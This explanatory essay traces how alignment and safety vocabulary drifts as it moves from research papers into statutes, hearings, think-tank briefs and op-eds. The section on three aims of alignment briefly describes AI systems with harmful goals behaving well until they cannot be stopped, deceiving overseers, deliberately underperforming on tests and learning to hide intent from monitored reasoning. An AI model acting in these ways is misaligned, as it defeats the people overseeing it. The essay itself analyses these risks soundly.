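# How technical AI alignment terms change meaning in policy documents, hearings and op-eds

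## What did these words mean to researchers, and how can a change of meaning be judged?

AI alignment is a research field that aims to make artificial intelligence systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what their developers or users intend. It developed alongside the wider field of AI safety, which works to prevent harm from AI systems. Around 2016, mostly specialists used the vocabulary of both fields, in workshop papers, research agendas and blogs. Since then, "alignment", "safety", "interpretability", "red-teaming" and "loss of control" have appeared in government reports, legislative hearings, statutes, executive orders and newspaper columns, often with different meanings from the ones researchers gave them.

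Meaning drift is a change in what a term refers to as it passes from one community or kind of document to another. A term can drift without anyone making a mistake, because statutes and experiments use words for different purposes. Drift becomes distortion when it leads readers to believe something the research does not support. Telling the two apart requires an earlier meaning to compare against, and the papers that defined the terms between 2016 and 2018 are the natural place to find it.

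### Research usage, 2016 to 2018

Alignment was at first a question about machines that did not yet exist. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, asked what design principles could keep the behaviour of increasingly intelligent and autonomous systems "aligned with the interests of the operators". One of their examples was a system that draws up plans for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. Its operators might approve of a plan to rent computing power but disapprove of one to multiply robotic laboratories in a way that would greatly harm the biosphere. They argued that the problem gets harder as systems become more capable, because a cleverer system is better at finding loopholes in the goal its designers wrote down. They therefore wanted solutions that would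 still work for systems far more capable than those of the day.

Two years later, Christiano (2018) gave a narrower definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, where an AI A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns the AI's motive, not its knowledge or skill. If the system goes to buy apples because it calculates that H likes them, when H really prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted. Christiano later called this sense "intent alignment" to distinguish it from broader uses.

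The usual reference for "safety" is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. It deals with accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that arises when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other implementation errors. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to finish, disable its own vision if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or try a wet mop in an electrical outlet while exploring ways to mop. The paper strongly supports work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but it treats accidents as a separate class of problem, which excludes deliberate misuse such as a burglar reprogramming the robot.

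Researchers already used "interpretability" loosely. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, concluded that the term "has no formal technical meaning" and that papers often claimed their models were interpretable without defining the word. Lipton divided its uses into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how the model works, because a person could step through the whole calculation, each part has an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure comes with guarantees. A post-hoc explanation is a useful account of an output after the fact, such as a sentence of justification or a similar past case. It may not reveal the mechanism, just as people readily explain their decisions while their brains remain black boxes. It is now common to use "interpretability" for research into what happens inside a model and "explainability" for the account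 a person receives, but in 2016 "interpretability" covered both.

AI researchers took the term "red-teaming" from military and cybersecurity practice, as Brundage, Avin and colleagues did in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines it more fully as an organised search for weaknesses "in a plan, organization, or technical system", often by a dedicated team that adopts an attacker's mindset and methods. By that definition, a red team could examine a company's habits and plans as well as its software. The 2020 report also described best practice in AI laboratories as being at an early stage, so governments did not yet have a settled routine to borrow.

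### An unsettled starting point

When Carroll (2018) surveyed the literature that December in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, there seemed to be no single accepted definition of AI alignment. Christiano had called the new definition "extremely imprecise", and had noted previously using "the alignment problem" for the problem of building systems that share human values and "control" for the task of getting a system to try to help.

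The definitions differed in substance as well as wording. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) framed the problem as creating agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. On a literal reading, the apple-buyer fails that standard because the user wanted oranges, so two texts from the same year classify the same case differently. Taylor and colleagues quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell on objectives that may not match "the values of the human race", a much larger group than the operators of one machine.

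Whether "safety" appears to have taken on a new meaning can depend on which earlier usage is the starting point. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety engineering, where a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They conclude that the word has since spread to cover both systemic injustice and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Amodei and colleagues provide a different starting point. They preferred practical problems, but they mentioned superintelligent agents with badly specified goals as an extreme scenario within the public discussion of accidents. Their usage therefore already included the extreme scenarios but not fairness. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that part of the shift they describe is a difference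 between safety in general and AI safety in particular, not only a change over time.

Researchers were also loose about what "safety" included. A footnote in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that some people count avoiding harmful bias as part of safety, and says the distinction matters little for the paper's purposes. A regulator with a legal mandate over "safety" would have to decide whether bias falls within it.

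People do not always apply a word the way they define it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that governs their use in practice. They suggest that many safety researchers would agree that their field is about reducing harm from AI in general, yet the same community often treats work on bias or privacy as marginal. An agency can also define a term one way and apply it another, so the evidence for what it means by the term includes the cases it takes up as well as the definition in its official documents.

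Drift has to be measured against the range of meanings a term had among researchers. In 2016, researchers used "interpretable" for after-the-fact explanations, among other things, so a regulation that uses the word that way is consistent with research usage. But telling readers that such an explanation exposes the model's mechanism would be a distortion.

The range of meanings researchers give a term also changes over time. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on the competing senses of alignment, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016 and to research on the danger of AI systems taking control from people. Other academics and industry researchers then adopted it, and it came to cover at least three distinct ideals. An official who used "alignment" in one of the newer senses in 2024 may have accurately followed researchers' usage at the time. In that case,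 the meaning had changed among researchers before any translator (anyone who restates technical work for policymakers) used the word. A fair comparison includes both the early definitions and researchers' usage in the year of the document.

### Four kinds of change

A word with two or more related meanings is polysemous. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, contrast such words with "ball", whose two senses, the object and the dance, are unrelated. Most AI vocabulary is polysemous, which makes drift easy to miss because the spelling stays the same and the new meaning resembles the old one. The change can be a widening, a narrowing, a substitution or an overclaim.

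A term widens when it takes in cases it used to leave out, as "safety" does when it comes to include a chatbot's effect on its users' mental wellbeing. The best-known kind of widening is concept creep, which the psychologist Nick Haslam described in *Concept Creep* (2016) as the gradual expansion of concepts to do with harm. These concepts expand horizontally to new kinds of case and vertically to milder ones. The standard example is "bullying", and *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* traces how its meaning changed. In the 1970s the word meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. It spread horizontally to adults in workplaces and to intimidation online, and vertically to acts that were unrepeated or unintended. Concept creep can draw attention to neglected suffering, but it can also weaken the word for the gravest cases. Fearnley and Habli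 see both effects in AI safety and decline to say whether the expansion is progress. Later psychologists extended the idea to concepts about preventing harm, including safety, but a word such as "interpretability" can widen without being an example of concept creep.

A term's meaning can also narrow. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking and has shrunk, for generative AI, to a hunt for flaws in individual models. This change is easy to overlook in a rule because a duty to red-team sounds the same under either meaning. A company can test its model and report that it has carried out red-teaming without examining how its own staff or its customers' other software might defeat the safeguards.

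Substitution replaces one concept with another. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards national security and crime. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) firmly distinguishes the two words, which are close in meaning in ordinary English. It treats safety as a matter of the risk a society will tolerate, and security as a matter of the policy a system's owner writes. A model could satisfy every access rule its owner had set and still be dangerous to the public. The institute's new name made the change visible, but an author can also keep the old word and change the concept, and then only a close reading of the definition will show it.

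Overclaiming exaggerates a finding without changing what the word refers to. LaCroix and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, a method in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper that popularised the method left open whether the network was really reasoning, but its title said that the method "elicits reasoning". A columnist could therefore repeat the overclaim by quoting the title accurately. A claim about what AI systems can do may go beyond the evidence in one year and be fair a few years later, so it has to be compared with what researchers had shown when it was made.

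How much blame speakers deserve for this is disputed. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic when speakers benefit from a word's familiar meaning and can fall back on its technical meaning when challenged, a practice they name "glosslighting". A foreseeable effect on a mixed audience is enough to meet their definition, even if the speaker did not intend to deceive. Critics therefore do not have to prove a motive, but this also makes the accusation easy to make, and published wording alone cannot show that readers were misled.

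Lawyers have traditionally been more tolerant of changes in meaning. In *Polysemy and the Law*, the legal scholar Daniel Hemel points out that people who write legal rules sometimes deliberately give a word a meaning that differs from its everyday one but is related to it. This can make rules quicker to communicate and easier to apply, but it can also confuse lay people and mislead the officials who decide cases. A bill's definition of "red-teaming" may therefore suit its purpose even if it differs from the one in the research literature.

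### Whether a change mattered

Many changes of meaning have no consequence beyond the page. Three questions pick out those that do:

- Did the changed wording reach an operative text or a recorded decision?
- Did it change who had to do what?
- Would the outcome probably have been the same without it?

An operative text is wording that creates a duty, a power, a budget or an exemption, which excludes preambles, speeches and press releases. The distinction matters for the European Union's AI Act, which refers to "alignment with human intent" in a recital, part of its explanatory preamble. A recital can guide how the articles are read but does not impose a duty of its own. Jha and colleagues point out that the Act does not distinguish between the different ideals called alignment. They worry, reasonably, that policymakers who mandate alignment audits will have no principled way to choose between,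 say, a test for demographic bias and a test for whether a model can copy itself. To show that the ambiguity had practical force, one would have to find an article, a code of practice or an enforcement decision that depended on it.

The test should include recorded decisions because some of the most consequential outcomes produce no law. After a misleading description has become accepted, a legislature may vote a bill down or a governor may veto it, and that decision is then the outcome to explain.

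To find out whether duties changed, one can read the same rule in each sense of the word. Suppose a law required every developer to red-team a model before release. Under the 2020 definition, the developer might have to let outsiders probe its plans and organisation. Under the narrow one, it could comply by having a few engineers spend a week trying to make the model misbehave. These obligations have different costs and fall on different people. If both readings had required the same people to do the same tests, only the wording would have changed.

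The hardest part is judging what would have happened without the new word. A government that has already decided to focus its AI institute on crime and national security may then rename it to match. The new word would appear in an official decision and the staff's work would change, but the word would not have caused either.

### What documents can prove

Documents are good evidence of how a term was defined on a given date, which draft introduced the definition, and, in hearing transcripts, which witness used a phrase before a legislator repeated it. Sometimes they also link a definition to a legal duty. If the definition changes between two drafts, a duty appears or disappears with it, and the rest of the bill stays the same, that is about the strongest evidence documents can give of such a link.

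They are much weaker evidence of what people understood and why they acted. Lipton's distinction applies to officials as well as to models. The reasons in a veto message are a post-hoc explanation, which may be sincere and informative without being a record of how the governor reached the decision. A phrase that is missing from the record can still have influenced a decision, because someone may have used it in a private meeting that nobody minuted.

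Comparing governments helps a little in judging whether wording affected a decision. If another government reached the same result with different vocabulary, the vocabulary was probably not decisive. The case that wording mattered is also weaker if lobbying, cost or a change of administration would explain the outcome on its own, though the lobbyists may have used the wording as a slogan. A claim that wording caused a decision is therefore seldom more than probable. Dates can rule out some of these claims, since new wording cannot have caused a decision that officials made before it appeared.

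## Who carries technical terms into government, and what happens to a term on the way?

A technical term usually reaches government in stages. Researchers coin it in a paper, an analyst explains it in a short brief, and a witness or staff member repeats the explanation to legislators. If a bill follows, its drafters write a definition, an agency may publish guidance on how to apply it, and journalists report the outcome. Some terms skip stages or go back a step, but each writer uses the term for a different purpose and drops the parts of its meaning that don't suit that purpose. "Foundation model" is a useful example because most of its route is documented.

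### From paper to statute

In 2021, researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. They added that training generally relies on self-supervision at scale, meaning that the model learns by predicting parts of its own data, without examples labeled by hand. A hedge like "generally" is harmless in a research paper, because readers can work out the meaning from the examples and no one is fined over a borderline case.

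Explainers are written for people who will never read the original paper. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, publishes *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of short briefs for policymakers on topics such as robustness and interpretability. A brief has room for a definition and some examples, but not for much of the debate over what a term should mean. Lipton found that researchers use "interpretability" in several senses, and someone who learns the word from a brief will probably learn only one of them.

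A witness at a hearing may have only a minute or two to explain a technical term. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at the policy research institute RAND, testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially in biosecurity. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Politico, 2023) reports that Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Romney's remark conveys how serious the risks seemed to him, but not their probability, time frame or mechanism.

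People who draft laws need a condition that someone can check, and can get stuck looking for one. O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, describes a task force that the New York City Council created in 2017 to examine the city's use of AI. One city agency objected that the proposed definition of "automated decision systems" might cover formulas in spreadsheets. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to working out which systems should be subject to oversight.

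California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, uses a computing threshold as its checkable condition. In *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), a handbook for legislative staff, Miranda Bogen traces the law's definition of "foundation model" to the Stanford paper. The drafters dropped self-supervision, kept the broad data and the wide range of tasks, and added that the model must be designed for "generality of output". Bogen expects disputes over all of these phrases. Most of the law's main duties, however, depend on the term "frontier model", which means a foundation model whose training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer can work that out from its own records without anyone agreeing on what the model can do.

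A checkable condition is a proxy for what worried legislators. For example, a small model "distilled" from a large one (trained to imitate it) may be good at something dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

Agency guidance can restore some room for judgement. The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", a category similar to foundation models, and its definition requires "significant generality". In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with an indicative test of whether a model was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model can meet this test and still fall outside the definition because it is narrow, or miss the test and still be covered. The Commission can also revise the figure without new legislation. However, as Stan Adams notes in the same handbook, the guidelines don't explain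 "competently", another word in the Act's definition.

The compute threshold in a law determines who has duties under it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites estimates that by May 2026 three models had passed 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more lay between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. California's definition of a frontier model covers the first three, while the EU's strictest tier starts at 10²⁵ and covers all of them.

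Cavello and colleagues interviewed legislative staff and found that drafters often reused existing definitions, whole or with light changes, even in laws with quite different aims. They also found that the assumptions behind the original wording were hard to see by then. A term can also stay in use after the order that introduced it is revoked. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large model that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by evading human control. Later bills turned the idea of evading human control into definitions of loss of control. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the dual-use framing remained in Commerce Department proposals and federal technical guidance.

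The handbook's editors think drafting has become more important since *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Congress can still let agencies define terms if it does so expressly, although the editors' introduction concludes that it no longer can. Their practical advice is sound anyway, because an agency can't count on the courts to accept its fix for a vague definition.

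### A small error in the units

The thresholds in these laws are a good place to watch a term go wrong, because the mistake is easy to check. "FLOP" stands for floating-point operation, a single calculation such as one multiplication. "FLOPs" with a small s is the plural, a quantity. "FLOPS" with a capital S usually means floating-point operations per second, which is a speed. The two are related in the way that distance is related to speed:

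total operations = operations per second × seconds of training

The laws set a threshold for the total number of operations. SB 53 refers to a quantity of "integer or floating-point operations" and does not mention seconds. Yet the executive summary of the CSIS comparison defines the unit of the training threshold as "FLOPs (floating-point operations per second)", which is a rate. The handbook from Cavello and colleagues has the same error in a heading, although its entry on the Commission's guidelines correctly describes a number of operations.

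Taken literally, the slip would mean that the law covered no developer. A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so one chip would need about 3,000 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. With 10,000 chips it would take about four months, which is a realistic training run for a large company. Reaching 10²⁶ operations *per second* would require about 100 billion such chips running at once. A threshold based on speed would also be easy to avoid, since a company could train the same model on fewer chips for longer.

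One likely source of the confusion is Executive Order 14110, which correctly used both units. It set one reporting threshold at 10²⁶ total operations for training a model and another at 10²⁰ operations per second for the speed of a large computing cluster.

By the test in the previous section, this is a substitution with no effect on policy, because it stayed in the explainers and the statutes use the right unit. CSIS's comparison of which models each law covers also treats the figures as totals. But if a staff member copied the explainers' wording into a bill's definitions, the resulting law would apply to nobody, and most of the people voting on it would not notice the mistake.

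### Measuring the gap

The best-known attempt to measure how far researchers and policy documents differ is *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020), which examines the term "AI" itself. The team surveyed two groups of AI researchers in 2019, 98 in the first and 86 in the second. They then took 40 English-language documents with "artificial intelligence" in the title from an international inventory of AI ethics guidelines. They used a textbook scheme to sort definitions by whether the standard is human performance or some ideal of correctness, and by whether the definition concerns thinking or behaviour. For example, "the imitation of human intelligence processes by machines" sets a human standard, while a definition about systems that take actions to achieve specific goals sets an ideal one.

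In the second survey, 65% of researchers chose as best an example definition that compared AI with an ideal standard. Among the definitions in policy documents, 57% compared AI with humans. A cruder check for the word "human" gave a similar result. It appeared in 28% of the researchers' own definitions and 62% of those in the documents. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

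These figures are less reliable than they look. Only 18 researchers wrote a definition of their own, and the two people who classified those definitions initially agreed on just 56% of them. The policy percentages are based on the 25 documents that had a definition, some of which came from companies and campaign groups rather than governments. The researchers' definitions and the policy documents were also written for different occasions, and a researcher might well use a human comparison when writing for the public.

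When asked about actual products, 80% of the researchers in the first survey agreed that automated licence plate readers are AI. Earlier work in Seattle by some of the survey's authors had found that city employees did not consider them AI. This matters because an official who does not think of a plate reader as AI will not apply an AI rule to it.

Krafft and colleagues worried that human-centred definitions of AI would draw regulators' attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use. They recommended the OECD's wording, which described systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". O'Shaughnessy identifies a weakness in this list, which arguably left out systems that generate text and images. The OECD had to update its definition after ChatGPT appeared, whereas a vague comparison with human intelligence would have covered ChatGPT from the start. Now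 that general-purpose models are everyday products, a human-centred definition also covers systems already in use.

Definitions also affect how analysts answer policy questions. At CSET, Murdick, Dunham and Melot used research publications to compare countries' progress in AI, which required deciding which papers count as AI. They found that the result of a simple model of competition depended strongly on that decision and on the choice of dataset. Their own method used machine learning to extend the judgements of a large group of AI experts to other papers. With it, they found that China was ahead in computer vision and making significant progress in robotics, while the United States was ahead in natural language processing. Two analysts could therefore give Congress opposite answers about whether the United States is ahead, without either making an error, if one used a definition that favoured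 image recognition and the other used one that favoured language. The rankings are several years old, but such comparisons still depend on how AI is defined.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) used a language-processing model to score 91 AI policies on five themes, including "safety and security" and "national security". The 20 policies filed under safety and security scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7) than for their own theme (53.3). Part of that overlap arises because the scoring guides for both themes include cybersecurity. The scores also measure only whether a topic is present, so a clause that exempts companies from a safety duty could score as highly as one that imposes it.

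### The translators

Many of the people who carry these terms into government work at think tanks, and they often take part in more than one stage of the process. Dewey Murdick, an author of the CSET study of definitions, later testified in the Senate as CSET's executive director, alongside Alstott. Rishi Bommasani, first author of the Stanford paper on foundation models, also co-wrote the expert report that shaped SB 53, and he became a vice-chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice. CSIS attributes much of the similarity between American and European rules to this overlap of people and to the small number of companies that comment on every draft. A term is less likely to change meaning by accident when the person who coined it also advises on the law, although the drafters still decide what to keep.

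RAND's route is harder to follow. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had seen it. Alstott stressed that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said this was because the document was not yet final. A search for the vocabulary of licensing in published reports would have missed the proposal.

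Other organisations train newcomers to do this work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs a summer fellowship in Washington, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) mentions that some fellows took on subjects entirely new to them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) describes the job as turning "ambitious ideas into actionable policy". Legislatures also have their own translators. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes reports that explain a subject without recommending a policy.

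Company policy teams sometimes write model text for laws. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a proposed transparency framework for legislators while several states were debating their bills. The proposal included the core duties in the state laws, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing risks. But CSIS found it surprising that Anthropic's was the only one of nine frameworks without measures to protect a model from theft or unauthorised access.

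Commercial language models are the newest way of translating technical terms for government. Carvão and colleagues report that many policymakers and analysts now use them to interpret and even score AI bills. They gave six models the same instructions and found that several reduced a law to its main subject. On the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 gave 100 for antitrust and almost nothing for industrial policy, while the researchers' own method gave 50 and 39. GPT-5.2, Claude and Kimi generally spread their scores more widely. It is uncertain how much the models with more concentrated scores missed, because the researchers' method tends to push every score towards the middle. Companies have since released newer models, but a staff member who reads only a summary still depends on what the summary presents as the bill's main subject.

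### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical skills in government for a year or two. Three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given CSET $97 million in two grants and RAND more than $15 million in 2023.

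Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that could benefit their funder, given Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to existential dangers would lead lawmakers to neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Her concern matters for vocabulary because a staff member who hears "AI safety" mostly from people worried about extinction may assume the term refers only to extinction risk.

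Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the organisation had played no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. He also said that rules on the most advanced models would cost rich companies such as OpenAI the most. Both men pointed out that other groups also fund congressional fellows. One is the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose AI fellows had substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, according to a news report reposted on belfry.rip.

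The Politico report gives detailed evidence of payments and placements. Politico also found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. This casts some doubt on the denials, though the same document said applicants need not share any particular worldview. The report has much less evidence about what the fellows wrote. Senator Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with a licensing plan, and Senator Young's said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy. The report does not identify a definition or clause that a fellow drafted.

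Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in a Fortune newsletter that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington" and that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". Politico had quoted critics who thought the arrangement was hidden, but it had also printed the replies and noted that Horizon lists its fellows on its website. Journalists need a stake to hold readers, and here Lazzaro presented as fact an accusation made by some of the people Politico had interviewed.

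The complaint has since come from the other political side. A later investigation, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, focused on fellows who had worked on export controls for advanced chips. It counted nine placements with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, so a simple partisan explanation is unlikely. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with evidence and reason, for promoting AI "doom".

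In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people drawn to effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied four places where it forms: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas keep reaching public debate whoever pays their salaries. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine rival communities, such as researchers on AI ethics, in the same depth, so their study cannot show that this one is unusually closed. But it does suggest that a term like "alignment" is most likely to lose meaning when a member uses it with an outsider, such as a senator, because members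 who have read the same forums can leave out the definition among themselves.

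## How did "alignment" come to mean instruction-following, democratic values and political neutrality?

By the time US senators held hearings on advanced AI in 2023, researchers were already using "alignment" for several different aims. Jha and colleagues sort these aims by what has to be aligned and what it has to be aligned to. They concentrate on three, which they call task reliability, social judiciousness and takeover avoidance.

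### Three aims with one name

Task reliability concerns behaviour that developers can measure on a particular task and judge against what they intended. A model falls short of this standard if it describes a photograph wrongly or invents a legal citation. On a strict reading, any output less competent than it could have been is a partial failure of alignment, so making a model more aligned is much the same as making it better at its tasks.

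Social judiciousness concerns AI systems in use, judged by a standard from outside the company, such as a view about fairness or social cohesion. A recommender system could maximise clicks exactly as its designers wished and still be misaligned because it addicts or polarises its users. Jha and colleagues put racially unrepresentative training data under this heading, along with complaints about "woke biases" in chatbots. In American politics those two complaints usually come from opposing sides, but both are based on comparing a system in use with a social standard that its developer may not share.

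Takeover avoidance means ensuring that future systems far more capable than people don't have goals that lead them to act against human interests and escape human control. Good behaviour is weaker evidence here than under the other two headings, because a system with harmful goals would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it.

The three aims can conflict. Suppose a company makes its model hallucinate less, meaning that it states fewer falsehoods as if they were facts. The model becomes more reliable and spreads less misinformation, which serves the first two aims. But someone worried about takeover may see the change as a step backwards unless the company adds specific countermeasures, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world, including its own situation, could be better at deceiving its overseers or deliberately underperforming in a test. Jha and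 colleagues explain the disagreement by the kind of harm each side has in mind, which can come from incompetent systems or from systems that are competent at the wrong thing.

This example is an argument rather than a measurement. Jha and colleagues propose future research on how much a reduction in hallucination adds to the skills needed for scheming. The effect also depends on how the company reduces hallucination. Teaching a model to admit that it doesn't know something doesn't necessarily make it more knowledgeable, and probably makes it easier to oversee.

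Jha and colleagues give another example that has better evidence. Developers can train a model to keep objectionable content out of its written reasoning. The model then behaves as they asked, but Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that such training can teach a model to hide its intent. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects may serve more than one aim. Filtering the training data, for example, could help with both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance, with little loss of the capabilities that matter for task reliability. They claim only that the aims sometimes conflict, and one good example is enough to show that.

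### How researchers widened the word

The meaning of "alignment" had begun to widen before legislators took much interest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow users' instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, then ranked several of the model's own answers. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its scores to adjust the first. The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

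Ouyang and colleagues presented this as progress on alignment. They wrote that large language models could produce outputs that were "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful to the user", and that models that did so were "not aligned with their users". An unhelpful answer from a chatbot is very different from the 2016 example of a machine that harms the biosphere while looking for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The change came from within the field. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who had each proposed a definition of alignment in 2018, co-wrote the paper, and they had long regarded learning from human feedback as a step towards controlling more capable systems.

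The method worked well enough that companies across the industry adopted it, and "alignment" became a common name for a stage in making a commercial model. An engineer could now say that a model had been through alignment, meaning that someone had fine-tuned it on human preferences. This could be true even if nobody knew what the model would do with more power.

### Human values and democratic values

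The meaning changed differently in policy documents, through the word "values". In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced 23 principles for AI. The tenth, "Value Alignment", is that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems should "align with human values throughout their operation". The eleventh lists some of those values, including dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. The phrase "highly autonomous" reflects the concern about future machines, but the listed values could also appear in a human rights charter. In 2018 California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles in a non-binding resolution.

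At the Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing of 16 May 2023, the discussion that came closest to alignment was also mainly about values. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 was more likely than comparable models to answer helpfully and truthfully and to refuse harmful requests, which is close to the InstructGPT sense of alignment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, testified that people more or less agreed on the values AI should honour, such as privacy and freedom from bias, and that current systems did not live up to them.

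Senator Chris Coons then asked about "constitutional AI", Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles. Altman replied that giving models values at the start was extremely important and that human feedback was another way to do it. He said society would set wide bounds within which users could choose a value system. Coons also said that China wanted its AI to reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened open societies and democracy. Within a few minutes, the conversation moved from a training method to competition between political systems. The method works with more than one set of values, so neither man misdescribed the research.

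The subcommittee's hearing of 25 July was closer to the older usage. Stuart Russell asked how people could keep power permanently over machines more powerful than themselves. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, listed alignment among four things that governments could influence, along with access to powerful systems, the systems' raw intellectual power and the scope of their actions. He used the term to mean that systems act as intended and in keeping with human values and norms. These two standards can conflict, since a user may intend something that society's norms forbid. A senator could reasonably have concluded from Bengio's description that alignment covers both obedience and good conduct.

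Between the two hearings, on 21 June, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published the SAFE Innovation Framework. Its "Foundations" passage required AI systems to "align with our democratic values at their core", and also called for protecting elections and stopping the Chinese government from writing the rules for AI. In December, Schumer's office held a closed forum for senators titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Within six months, one office had used the word for both democratic values and the prevention of catastrophe. In these cases, the change in meaning did not reach binding law. The framework only stated priorities, the forums led to a nonbinding policy roadmap in 2024, and Congress did not enact the licensing system for advanced models that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed after the hearings.

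### Two meanings in European law

The European Union's AI Act uses "alignment" in at least two technical senses. Recital 110 lists risks that international discussions have identified in the most capable general-purpose models, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The phrase doesn't specify whether the intent is the developer's, the user's or the public's, but its position next to "control" suggests a concern with people's ability to direct the system rather than with fairness. The recital lists harmful bias and models that copy themselves as separate risks. That separation weakens the complaint from Jha and colleagues that the Act conflates different ideals, at least for this recital.

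The other use is in Annex XI, where it has legal force. The Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to keep technical documentation that covers, among other things, "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Here alignment is something a developer does to a model during training, as in the InstructGPT paper. A company can therefore meet this requirement by describing its fine-tuning, whereas the recital's sense would require it to document evidence that people can control the model. This matters less in practice because a separate article already requires these companies to evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks.

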